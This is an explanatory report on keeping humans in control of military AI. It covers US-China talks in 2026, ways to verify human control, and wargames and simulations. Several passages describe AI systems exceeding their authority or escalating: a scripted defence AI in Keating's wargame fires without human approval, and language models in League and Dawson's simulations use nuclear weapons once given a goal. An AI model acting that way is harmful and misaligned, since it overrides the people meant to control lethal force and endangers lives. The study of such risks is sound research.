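A leader can promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches with more confidence than to keep them in control of patrol boats. Nuclear launches involve few weapons and many people, and the leader can know that the equipment requires officers to act. An adversary also has reason to believe the promise, since few leaders want a machine that could start a nuclear war without them. The exception is a government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if that happened,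 though by most accounts the process still involved officers in a bunker.

In December 2024 Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions". The law states this as policy but sets no penalty for violating it. In its 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review*, the Pentagon had gone further by promising to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

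The Lima statement leaves out much of what AI can do to inform a president's decision. If a president orders retaliation within six minutes of a software warning that missiles are coming, a human has still controlled the decision. Brzezinski came close to advising retaliation on the basis of a training tape. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a Pentagon plan to connect sensors and commanders across the armed forces, with AI helping to interpret incoming data. One of the plan's five lines of effort is to bring nuclear command and communications into the same network. AI could then filter much of what a president sees before deciding whether to use nuclear weapons, although the plan would not let AI launch them.

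The pledges also do not cover conventional weapons. An autonomous weapon that damaged a missile-warning radar could create pressure for nuclear use even if every nuclear weapon stayed under human control. The United States and Russia now have fewer agreements to rely on, because New START, which limited their nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

### Washington and Beijing in 2026

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). He kept the dispute over chip exports out of the proposal. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two countries held their first AI dialogue that month, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

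Both governments announced the results on 26 September, after Xi's visit to Washington. China's list in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) includes an AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for AI incidents. Separately, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that such working-level contacts suggest an effort to make stability more durable than personal diplomacy can.

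The incident channel is probably the less relevant of the two for a shooting at sea. Bessent described it as a way to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving a country's models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). That suggests incidents such as a model attacking foreign computer networks. A patrol boat that fires because of faulty AI could fall under both arrangements, and each office might assume the other was making the call. As of mid-November, public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

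Disagreements within the US administration were holding up talks on a US-China military memorandum, according to a mid-November South China Morning Post report relayed in *The US and China are preparing a memorandum to prevent military incidents* (Tserkovny, 2026), an article in a Russian magazine. Negotiators were trying to finish before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that week.

Before that meeting, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how to keep "human judgment firmly in command" of AI (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). On 20 November, back from Shenzhen, he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with "SI", and that it "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve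 humans, Bessent says*, 2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.

Taken literally, Bessent's statement covers much more than the Lima statement, but how much more is unclear because he began with "any military decisions" and ended with "major" actions. One boat firing on one frigate is not a major operation, though it could lead to one. He also said that no major operation should be "launched without a human being involved". Somebody programmed and launched the drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, so even that attack involved a human being.

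The agreement rests on Bessent's account, and no written statement released after the talks included it. China's account said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". That phrase had already appeared in the headline of *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), which covered China's account of the September talks. By 28 November neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

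One side often reports agreements from these summits that the other does not confirm. After the leaders met in Beijing in May, the White House said they had agreed that Iran cannot have nuclear weapons and that North Korea should give up its own. Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* notes that Chinese statements affirmed neither. In September China did address Iran in writing, but said only that Iran should honour its own commitment not to develop nuclear weapons. The White House again reported an agreement that Iran can never have one, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

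The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and the Shenzhen understanding may yet appear in a joint text, perhaps in weaker words. Until it does, an American captain who meets an uncrewed Chinese boat cannot assume that a person will decide whether it fires, because China has not said so.

### Can one state check another's promise?

Nuclear inspectors can use physical measurements to check compliance with a treaty. In an example from Fujimoto and Benz, a 1987 treaty banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, and inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz argue that no equivalent measurement exists for AI. Researchers are developing ways to work out what happens inside a neural network, but these methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

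Better tools of that kind would still not settle whether humans are in control, because the requirement for human approval may be only a software setting. Astria could change it the day after Belmar inspected a boat.

Belmar can sometimes show that a person was not involved. If a boat fires half a second after detecting a target, nobody approved that shot individually. If it fires on a ship while its radio link is jammed, it did not need approval at that moment. But a slow response doesn't prove that a person was thinking, since the software could wait. Jamming the boats to see what they do is also dangerous during a crisis.

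In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armed forces record each engagement, including what the operator saw and did, and keep the recording secret. The forces would give an international body only a *hash*, a short string of characters computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. If a dispute arose later, the government could release the recording, and the body could confirm that nobody had edited it since. Astria could use such a recording to show that its operator had refused permission, without handing over the boat's code.

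The method cannot show whether the original recording was honest or whether the operator exercised any judgement. An investigation would also take longer than most crises allow.

States could learn more about judgement by inviting each other's officers to exercises in which operators have to catch wrongly labelled targets. But the hosts would presumably send their best crews and hide how the software works. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control, and they see confidence-building measures as another tool. These measures rely on openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. For the shoal, that suggests promises about where the boats go and how they move, which Belmar's frigate can check with its own radar whether a person or software is steering.

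## How scenario exercises test human control

Researchers have to use invented crises to study whether a hotline, an agreed distance between forces or a person at the controls would prevent a war between Astria and Belmar, because Astria can't provoke a real crisis to find out. How much they can learn depends on how the exercise is designed.

### Four kinds of exercise

In a table-top exercise, experts talk through a written scenario, usually without anyone playing the enemy. DefenseScoop (2024) describes one linked to unofficial talks between American and Chinese AI experts. In the scenario, a weapon from one imaginary country killed a pilot from another, and the first country tried to show that its algorithm was at fault. Participants quickly recognised that nobody would believe this in such a tense relationship. Ministers in a real crisis might well disbelieve it too, but the exercise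 recorded only what people in a meeting expected.

In a wargame, players make decisions and then face the results. Appleget, Kline and Burks stress that US military doctrine defines wargames by the people who make decisions in them, so a computer simulation of combat doesn't count. Most defence wargames explore a problem, and organisers generally run them only once. Goldblum and Reddie argue in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* (2023) that such a game shows at best one possible future. If a game with autonomous boats ends in war, nobody can tell whether the boats caused it, because there was no matching game without them.

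An experimental wargame supplies the matching game. Researchers run the same scenario many times and change one feature between groups of players.

In a model simulation, language models make the decisions. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts with three models and measured how often they chose civilian or dual-use targets and how much civilian harm they accepted. Drinkall does not claim to know the correct decision in each case, or to predict how versions of the models adapted for military use would behave.

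| Exercise | Question it can answer |
| --- | --- |
| Table-top exercise | What do experts think matters, and where do they disagree? |
| Single wargame | Can a certain chain of events happen, and how do players explain their part in it? |
| Repeated experimental wargame | Does changing one feature change what players do? |
| Model simulation | How does this model behave with these instructions and rules? |

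Some studies combine these methods. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), for example, compared how 214 national security experts and language models handled a fictional crisis between the United States and China.

### How to build an experiment

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. Russia may have reacted differently because the jet had a crew, or because this was the second incident in two months. Nobody can rerun the second incident without a crew, so Lin-Greenberg designed an experiment in *Wargame of Drones* (2022).

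Lin-Greenberg randomly assigned 28 players with military experience to seven teams, each acting as an American military planning cell. The scenario was a territorial dispute between two invented countries, Katunia and the American ally Dakastan. A Katunian missile shot down an American reconnaissance plane in Dakastan's airspace. Four teams read that the plane was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three read that it was an MC-12 and that all four people aboard died. The rest of the scenario was identical.

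Each team had 30 minutes to write a response plan for a senior commander. Note-takers recorded the discussions and afterwards asked every team the same questions. To compare the plans, Lin-Greenberg ranked a show of force above a diplomatic rebuke and below a military strike.

It is hard to change only one feature of a scenario. An MC-12 costs about $17 million and a Predator just over $4 million, so the two groups lost aircraft of different value as well as different numbers of people. The design also could not separate the effect of having a crew from the effect of four deaths. Lin-Greenberg therefore surveyed 158 American officers using a similar scenario, in which the pilot of the crewed aircraft died in some versions and survived in others. The officers favoured a harsher response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot survived.

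The survey used a five-point scale: no action (1), diplomatic protest (2), economic sanctions (3), show of force (4) and limited airstrike (5). Averages can hide disagreement between officers. If ten officers all choose sanctions, their average score is 3, but it is also 3 if five choose no action and five choose an airstrike on the missile site.

Players also need options that could prove the researcher wrong. Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*, call this neutrality. A game that offers ten ways to attack and one way to negotiate is likely to escalate because of the options it gives players. Their game, SIGNAL, has three invented countries, and the researchers vary which nuclear weapons the players hold. Thousands of people have played it, and the online version logs every move and message. To get data on this scale, the designers gave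 up battlefield detail and the contact with professional policymakers that other games offer.

To test the incident at the shoal, a researcher could ask teams to play Belmar's cabinet. Half the teams would get a scenario in which an officer ordered the shot that killed four sailors, and half would get one in which software fired without approval. Telling the teams which had happened would remove the doubt that makes the real situation dangerous, but if the researcher left them to guess, some might guess wrong and respond to the other group's scenario.

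### What can make the results misleading

Players in scenario exercises know nobody will die. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, thinks it is a leap to conclude that players would behave like policymakers who face the destruction of cities. Lin-Greenberg warns that low stakes and short timelines may make players accept more risk. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, add that games push players to act when they might wait in a real crisis. This suggests that games overstate escalation, although players also lack the fear and exhaustion that could make real leaders lash out.

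An experiment can partly get around this problem by comparing groups. If low stakes make every team more reckless by a similar amount, the difference between groups may still be about right. But knowing that the dead are imaginary probably weakens players' reaction to losing a crew more than their reaction to losing a drone. If so, a game would understate the difference between the two reactions.

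In *Wargaming for International Relations research*, Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) argue that wargames are closer to real decision-making than other methods because players, unlike survey respondents, argue with each other and face the consequences of their choices. Tecott, who reviewed the article, replies that a wargame can be more realistic than a survey and still not be realistic enough. She also questions their advice to use wargames to explain decisions but not to predict them, since a researcher who has found the cause of a decision should be able to say something about when it will happen again.

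Players may also differ from the people they represent. Keating (2026), in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, describes playing a Chinese general in a Hoover Institution wargame in Washington in autumn 2025, alongside staffers and China specialists. Their decisions are better evidence of what informed Americans expect from Chinese generals than of what Chinese generals would do. Lin-Greenberg's players represented people much like themselves, but elected leaders might care more about public opinion than officers do.

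The designer of a game about autonomous weapons has to decide what the machines do. If the designer writes a rule that Astria's boats fire on any ship within a mile, and the game ends in war, the players' reactions are evidence, but the shot that started the war resulted from the designer's assumption. Many games also have referees, known as a white cell, who decide what happens after each move. Goldblum and Reddie warn that referees could steer a game towards the result a sponsor wants. Lin-Greenberg avoided most of these problems by having no enemy team, but this meant nobody could learn how Katunia would have responded to the American plans.

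The scenario may make players more or less aggressive. The Hoover Institution (2023) briefed players in a US-China game that Beijing had accused Washington of "playing with fire" and that Chinese vessels were shadowing an American carrier group. Players who read this before the incident may well be more willing to fight than players given a calmer brief.

Instructions matter too. League and Dawson had AI models play two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The models avoided war when they set their own goals, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons once that side was told to settle the dispute on its terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. An earlier, much more violent game had assigned players goals and made them choose moves from a menu, while this one let them set their own goals and write their own moves. League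 and Dawson say they do not know which change mattered.

### How many games are enough?

A single game that ends in inadvertent escalation shows that such escalation can happen in that design, but it is very weak evidence of how often. At 95% confidence, the result is compatible with any true rate from 5% to 100%.

A run of peaceful games can also leave open a substantial risk of inadvertent escalation. If each game independently has the same chance *p* of inadvertent escalation, the chance that ten games all avoid it is (1 − *p*)^10. When *p* is 26%, this is 0.74^10, or about 5%. Ten peaceful games are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 26%.

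| Games played, none with escalation | Highest rate still compatible at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A comparison between groups needs fewer games if the difference is very large. In Lin-Greenberg's games, all three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes anyway, the chance that these would be the three that lost a crew is 1 in 35, or about 3%, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The size of the effect is much less certain, because none out of four is compatible with a true strike rate of up to 53%. Lin-Greenberg considers the sample too small for statistical inference and relies more on what the players said.

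Smaller differences take far more games to detect. If escalation happened in 50% of games with autonomous boats and 20% of games with crewed ones, a researcher would need about 39 games of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With four players per game, that would require 312 people, and busy officers are hard to recruit. The players also can't be treated as independent observations, since people on the same team persuade each other.

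League and Dawson write that most of the "analytic" wargames they reviewed lacked adequate statistics or enough control games. They hope AI players will make it practical to run many games. But 300 runs of one model with one set of instructions mainly show how that model responds to those instructions. Researchers would still need games with human players to find out whether people respond the same way.

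### UNIDIR's exercises on the human element

In the largest table-top study of human control, UNIDIR held six regional exercises between September 2020 and June 2021 with 198 technical, military and legal experts from 75 countries, including some nominated by their governments. *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand, 2021) summarises the results. It names only 71 of the 75 countries, including the United States, Russia and Ukraine but not China, Israel or Türkiye.

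The exercises used a model called the "iceberg", which Persi Paoli had developed with Merel Ekelhof. In this model, the attack is the visible tip, and the earlier decisions about rules of engagement, targets and weapons are the much larger part under water. After a trial run, the organisers focused on the attack to leave more time for discussion, and left out the planning stage, where Ekelhof thinks people exercise much of their control.

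All four scenarios involved fighting on land in a war between two states. They differed in whether the target was fixed or mobile, whether people were inside, whether its location was known, and how much danger the attack posed to civilians and civilian buildings. For each of five steps in the attack, the experts chose the human role from four options: full direct control, a human in the loop, a human on the loop, or a human out of the loop. They did this first in the abstract and then for each scenario.

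Technical experts judged what was feasible, military experts what was useful, and legal experts what was lawful.

| Step | What happens | What experts tended to choose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find; fix and track | The system looks for the target, identifies it and follows it | More autonomy than elsewhere; legal experts wanted a human in the loop if civilians were at higher risk |
| Target | Final checks of risk, law and rules of engagement | With civilians at higher risk, direct control for more of the legal experts; technical and military experts would also accept a human in the loop |
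| Engage | The weapon fires, or someone calls off the attack | The strictest control in most scenarios |
| Assess | Someone judges the damage and whether to attack again | The widest spread of answers, with military experts the most open to autonomy |

The technical experts thought that AI would remain brittle, meaning that it could fail when conditions differed even slightly from what it had seen before. They expected armed forces to introduce autonomy gradually, though reckless ones might not wait. They also noted that road signs and sensors can help a self-driving car find its way, whereas an enemy will try to jam and deceive a weapon. Some complained that armed forces spent too little on testing.

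The military experts valued speed, accuracy and the ability to fight without a radio link. They saw no reason for an armed force to use a weapon it did not understand and could not limit. They pointed out that a new weapon is of little use without doctrine, training and organisation, and expected these to reduce the risks.

The legal experts said that assessing whether an attack is lawful starts well before the mission, but that someone must check that it is still lawful when it happens. Depending on the circumstances, they thought it might be enough for a person to approve or veto the machine's actions without directly controlling every step. This requires a working link to the weapon, and without one they wanted special safeguards against unlawful attacks.

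The experts did not reach a consensus on any scenario. Most chose some human involvement between the two extremes. The format may partly explain these middle choices, since people often avoid the ends of a scale. UNIDIR used the scores to start discussions and did not intend them as statistical evidence.

### Where the experts disagreed

Views were most divided on who should control the decision to fire at a target in a known location with little or no risk to civilians. They were spread almost evenly over all four options. Military experts also disagreed about weapons without a radio link. Some saw an important advantage in them, while others worried that commanders would lose track of the weapon and be unable to intervene.

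Several disputes went beyond the scenarios. The experts left open whether to judge an autonomous weapon against a fixed standard or against how well people do the same job. They did not settle whether a machine may make the value judgements that international humanitarian law requires, or whether it may use a person's age or gender as a clue to their legal status. They also did not know whether commanders would take more risks with an autonomous weapon.

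Persi Paoli and colleagues nevertheless conclude that weapons without human control or supervision at any step are not technically feasible, militarily desirable or legally permissible. The claims about feasibility and desirability look weaker now. If Alexander Kokhanovskyy's account of Ukraine's "Terminator mode" test is true, an armed force found such an attack possible and worth trying about three years later. A human decided to launch, but that decision came before the five steps that the experts discussed.

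The exercises provide limited evidence about crises. Every scenario began after war had broken out, no enemy team responded, and some experts missed information about the opposing forces. The exercises recorded how much control experts wanted but did not test whether an operator with that control would have stopped a mistaken attack. They also did not cover AI decision-support systems.

### Exercises in 2025 and 2026

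Some recent exercises have focused on computer networks instead of weapons. In July 2026, CSIS asked members of Congress how they would respond to AI-enabled Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure during a conflict over Taiwan, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*. The Hoover Institution's autumn 2025 game was closer to the incident at the shoal because it included an AI-enabled defensive system that made a crisis worse.

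The US Army has asked a question similar to UNIDIR's about cyber defence. Its first AI table-top exercise, in September 2025, involved about 15 chief executives, according to DVIDS's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*. In the second, Breaking Defense reported, executives from 14 technology companies worked through a crisis set in 2027 that had grown into a cyber war against American military networks. The Army is considering a "risk continuum", a policy on when to let AI agents act more freely. Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's cyber adviser, suggested the Army might accept more risk under heavy attack than in peacetime.

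Loosening human control as tension rises may be sensible for network defence, where a mistake might disconnect a healthy computer. If Astria applied the same policy to armed boats, it would loosen control when a mistaken shot is most likely to start a war.

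## Wargames in which people command autonomous systems

In a wargame that RAND described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), players loosened human control over their weapons during a crisis to show that they were serious. The crisis ended in a missile attack on Japanese and American ships. Other wargames suggest that uncrewed aircraft can calm a crisis, or that people refuse to give weapons full autonomy. Whether these results conflict depends largely on what players had to decide in each game.

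### A crisis between thinking machines

RAND set its game in a future East Asia where China, the United States, Japan and South Korea had all deployed large numbers of autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese foundation that works on security policy, published an account of the game in December 2020. The crisis unfolded as follows:

1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision-support system. This had little effect because the carrier was not very modern.
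2. Japan and the United States held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous. China only watched.
3. China's AI ordered a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
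5. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their autonomous aircraft.
6. Japan and the United States decided that China had gone too far and sank a crewed submarine. These were the first deaths.
7. China launched a full-scale missile attack on the Japanese and American fleets, causing damage and casualties. The fleets withdrew out of range, and China declared victory.

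The game stopped there, but the American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

This was inadvertent escalation in the narrow sense. The Chinese side deliberately attacked a ship and aircraft with nobody on board, perhaps thinking this carried little risk, and its opponents responded by killing a submarine crew.

RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account, which describes nothing like a flash war, misunderstanding looks more important than speed. A blockade takes days to fail, and people chose to sink the submarine after judging China's behaviour as a whole.

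### How much the designers decided

Laoshi was a fictional AI, so a player, a referee or a designer must have thought of sending one destroyer to one port. The Americans' confusion was real, but it came from a person's guess about how an AI might behave. A real system might have blockaded every port or advised against a blockade.

The scenario also started close to war, with China announcing that it would impose its will on everyone else. RAND calls the report exploratory. Its lessons come from one game, with no comparison game in which all the forces had crews.

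The players' reactions are better evidence than the machines' behaviour. RAND used them to compare how each side combined people and machines. In the game, the United States and Japan mostly let people make the decisions and exposed machines to attack. RAND thinks this makes escalation less likely, because people can intervene and losing a machine gives them less reason to retaliate. China instead left many decisions to AI, which confused its opponents, and put a human crew on its submarine, so the sinking caused deaths that gave China a reason to retaliate.

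The drawback of the more cautious combination was that it left the United States and Japan reacting to China, which chose when to escalate. Supporters of human control should take this seriously, but one game can't show that human control was the cause. The two sides also had different aims, and a country that wants to change the status quo usually has to move first.

### Autonomy as a signal

Players in RAND's game used their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. Japan and the United States, for example, limited their own choices by setting their missile defences to fully autonomous. Cold War strategists compared this kind of commitment to a game of chicken in which one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window.

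Keating's *How AI could make wars go nuclear* retells Michael Horowitz's thought experiment about the Cuban missile crisis, in which Kennedy programs the navy's weapons to fire on any Soviet ship that crosses the blockade line. If Khrushchev believed this, he would have a strong reason to turn his ships around, because Kennedy could no longer back down. But if a captain crossed the line by mistake, the weapons might start a war that neither leader wanted.

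This kind of signal is hard to send because, unlike a steering wheel thrown from a car, a ship's autonomy setting is not visible from outside. China only watched the exercise, perhaps because it missed the signal, disbelieved it, or correctly saw that missile defences threaten only an attacker.

If the other side does believe the signal, it may prepare for war instead of backing down. In *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (Anderson, Keating and Patja, 2026), Keating recounts asking a former head of US Strategic Command how he would respond if North Korea fully automated its nuclear launches. The commander doubted that North Korea would do this, but said that if it did, he would recommend a much more aggressive American nuclear posture.

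RAND also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. A brigade of robots in West Berlin in 1961 would have been easier to attack than American soldiers, and Washington could more easily have accepted its loss. However, RAND adds that allies may not see replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones as a weaker commitment, so the effects on adversaries and allies may differ.

### Losing a machine and losing a crew

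Lin-Greenberg found that uncrewed aircraft could make a crisis easier to contain. In his experiment, only the teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes on Katunia. He calls this pattern "remote-controlled restraint". *Game of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019) described these games three years before the full study appeared.

All four teams that lost a drone responded. One moved later flights further from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the attack. Another wanted to take the matter to the United Nations, threaten sanctions, give future drones a fighter escort and threaten force if Katunia attacked again. A third combined a diplomatic protest with a higher alert level and another reconnaissance flight. The fourth chose a show of force near the disputed region. Players worried that Katunia might shoot at a crewed aircraft next if they did nothing.

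The players were not very upset, though. An Army officer joked about where to bury the survivors, and a teammate suggested sending Katunia a bill. The officer also said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." Only one of the four teams considered a military operation to recover or destroy the wreckage, and only if it was easy.

The mood was different on the teams that lost a crew, where an Army colonel said, "The gloves are off." Two of the three teams decided to send forces into Katunia to bring back the bodies, although they knew this was risky and violated international law. The third thought Katunia had probably removed the bodies already and asked for them through diplomats.

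Lin-Greenberg found that discussion on all the teams centred on practical questions, such as how to prevent another attack without starting a war. Anger was not the main reason for the strikes. On one team, a cyber officer wanted to move forces into position but use them only if Katunia did not change its behaviour. An aviator wanted to hit the type of missile launcher that had shot down the aircraft, while an Army officer proposed destroying a whole company of launchers or a command centre. The team settled on one missile site, which an American aircraft could hit from Dakastan's airspace. Another team chose aircraft hangars to reduce the risk of killing anyone.

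Two real incidents fit the pattern. In 2019 Iran shot down an American drone worth $130 million. President Trump pointed out that nobody had been in it, and the United States responded with a cyberattack. In 1969 North Korea shot down a crewed American reconnaissance plane, killing 31 people, and the United States sent a large naval force. But President Nixon ordered no strike, so the games may overstate how readily a government would use force after losing a crew.

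Lin-Greenberg's players responded to the loss of a single aircraft. He expects less restraint if a rival keeps shooting down drones, especially if the country losing them has few. In another of his games, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones when they expected little retaliation. A government that uses drones could therefore face more incidents, each less likely to lead to war.

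These drones were unarmed and remotely piloted, and they were the targets of the attack. At the shoal, an autonomous boat killed four sailors, so Belmar's cabinet would be in much the same position as the teams that lost four people, all of which recommended strikes. But those teams had no reason to think that Katunia had fired by mistake, and the games do not show how much an apology from Astria would help.

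### Not knowing how a rival uses AI

For *Algorithmic Stability*, CSIS ran two table-top exercises in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green State, whose ally Orange State had a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had a second-strike capability.

CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups. One group received an intelligence estimate of how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and government, and learned that the two countries were about equal. The other group knew that Purple used AI but not how. Both groups otherwise played the same game, in which Purple followed a script that made the crisis worse in each of three rounds.

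| Round | What Purple did | Players who knew about its AI | Players who did not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Confronted Orange over the dispute | Chose the mildest options more often (10 times, against 4) | Chose mid-level pressure more often (60% of choices, against 36%) |
| 2 | Hit Orange's bases with missiles, killing up to 20 of its personnel and four Green advisers | Saw a risk of limited conventional retaliation | Saw a similar risk |
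| 3 | Attacked both countries, including Green's satellites and warning radars, and threatened to use nuclear weapons | Chose limited strikes | Chose heavier strikes, but no nuclear weapons |

When choosing targets, players who knew about Purple's AI talked about disrupting the software that advised its leaders, hoping to slow the crisis and give people time to respond. They were reluctant to hit data centres, which often share sites with civilian power and telecommunications. Players who didn't know about the AI preferred to destroy weapons. Some players worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its AI with old data and make bad advice worse.

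Both groups wanted more surveillance in the first round, although they realised that Purple's warning software might mistake it for preparation for an attack. They decided that the information was worth the risk and tried to reassure Purple through diplomacy. The group that knew less made more diplomatic contacts.

CSIS concluded that AI had no observable effect on the players' general strategy. However, the experiment compared players who understood a rival's AI with players who did not. No group faced a rival without AI, so the experiment cannot show whether AI itself makes a crisis more dangerous. CSIS asks for future studies to include such a group, along with more players and more people from outside the United States. The script also ruled out a flash war, because Purple's machines could not react to anything the players did.

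The lack of a difference in most comparisons is also weak evidence. With about 15 people in each group, CSIS had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was about as large as a jump from 25% to 75%. Players in each group also discussed the crisis together, so their choices were not independent.

The heavier strikes in the third round were the only statistically significant difference among about six comparisons. If knowing about the rival's AI made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%. The finding could easily be due to chance, but the players gave a plausible reason for striking harder. They thought a strong response would make up for what they did not know and shock Purple into stopping.

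If the result holds up, Astria's secrecy about its AI may lead Belmar to hit harder once fighting starts, because Belmar cannot tell what Astria's boats will do next.

### Robot vehicles as bait

A wargame of a much smaller battle gives some idea of how officers might use such machines day to day. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial board game about ground combat. American and Russian companies (perhaps 100 to 200 soldiers each) fought each other using robotic combat vehicles. Players played one baseline game and one with AI, and discussed the vehicles' strengths and weaknesses as they played.

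Compared with both crewed and fully autonomous vehicles, the remotely operated ones had clear disadvantages that the enemy could easily exploit. This was partly because the designers' rules made remote control vulnerable to jamming. But jamming is also a problem in real combat, and a requirement for a person to approve every shot would be hardest to keep when it occurs.

Players sent the robotic vehicles ahead as armed scouts, and often explicitly as bait. Drawing fire from a hidden enemy can save lives in a battle, but the tactic is much more dangerous in a crisis. If an Astrian commander sent an uncrewed boat towards Belmar's frigate to see how it would react, the frigate's captain could not know that the boat was only a probe. Lin-Greenberg's other game suggests that the captain would also be more willing to shoot at it than at a crewed ship.

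The discussions changed how players used the vehicles. They also revealed weaknesses that designers would have to reduce before commanders were likely to accept the vehicles, and capabilities that commanders would have to understand fully to use the vehicles well. Tarraf and colleagues mainly wanted to show that such games can help officers and engineers agree on what to build. Two games may be enough for that aim, which is more modest than predicting escalation, but they are too few to show which vehicle would win a battle.

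### Whether to switch the system on

In recent games at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, players explicitly choose how much control to give a machine. *AI GONE AWRY Game* (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, 2024) documents a series of games, run from August 2023 to November 2024, about a crisis over Taiwan. The players came from government, the armed forces, industry and universities. The human players in *Human vs. Machine*, the comparison of experts with language models, came from games in the same research programme.

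In the American version, described in the Hoover Institution's *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* (2023), players act as deputies to cabinet members. Chinese militia boats manoeuvre dangerously around an American carrier group and fire on one of its helicopters. The group's commander holds fire but asks for permission to use a new AI system that would coordinate all the ships' defences. The system has passed its tests but has never been used in a crisis. It can act fully autonomously or leave the final decision to fire to a person. Full autonomy makes the group 25 to 30% more effective in combat because it can engage targets faster.

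The president in the game wants advice that will protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. This ranking and the briefing, which describes crews as overworked and existing defences as too slow, encourage players to switch the system on. If most groups do so, the result reflects the briefing as much as the players' own judgement.

*How AI could make wars go nuclear* describes a wargame in autumn 2025 in which Keating played the Chinese side. China had a similar system that had been right 95% of the time in tests. His group switched it on but required a person to give the final order to fire. A few days later in the scenario, the system malfunctioned and fired on an American vessel anyway, killing some of the people on board. American politicians demanded retaliation, and the United States came close to an official alliance with Taiwan.

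All the groups chose to keep a person in the loop and kept to that choice however bad the crisis became. In the conversation with Anderson, Keating said that players seemed to regard automation as a form of escalation in itself. This is encouraging for supporters of human control, but it comes from one participant's account of one session. The players also did not risk losing a real ship while they waited for approval, and people who know that a game is about AI may be unusually suspicious of it.

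The malfunction was scripted, so the game could not test whether a person would have stopped a mistaken shot. But it does illustrate that a human-in-the-loop setting, which is usually software too, may fail along with the system it is supposed to restrain. Keating's group had chosen the cautious option and still had to deal with an attack that nobody had ordered.

Other recent games have focused more on the AI than on the people. *Playing the Adversary* (National Security Institute, 2026) describes a November 2025 game in which NATO defence attachés faced an opponent played by AI in a fictional Arctic crisis. The organisers wanted to know whether the AI could play a state credibly, and did not assess the attachés' decisions.

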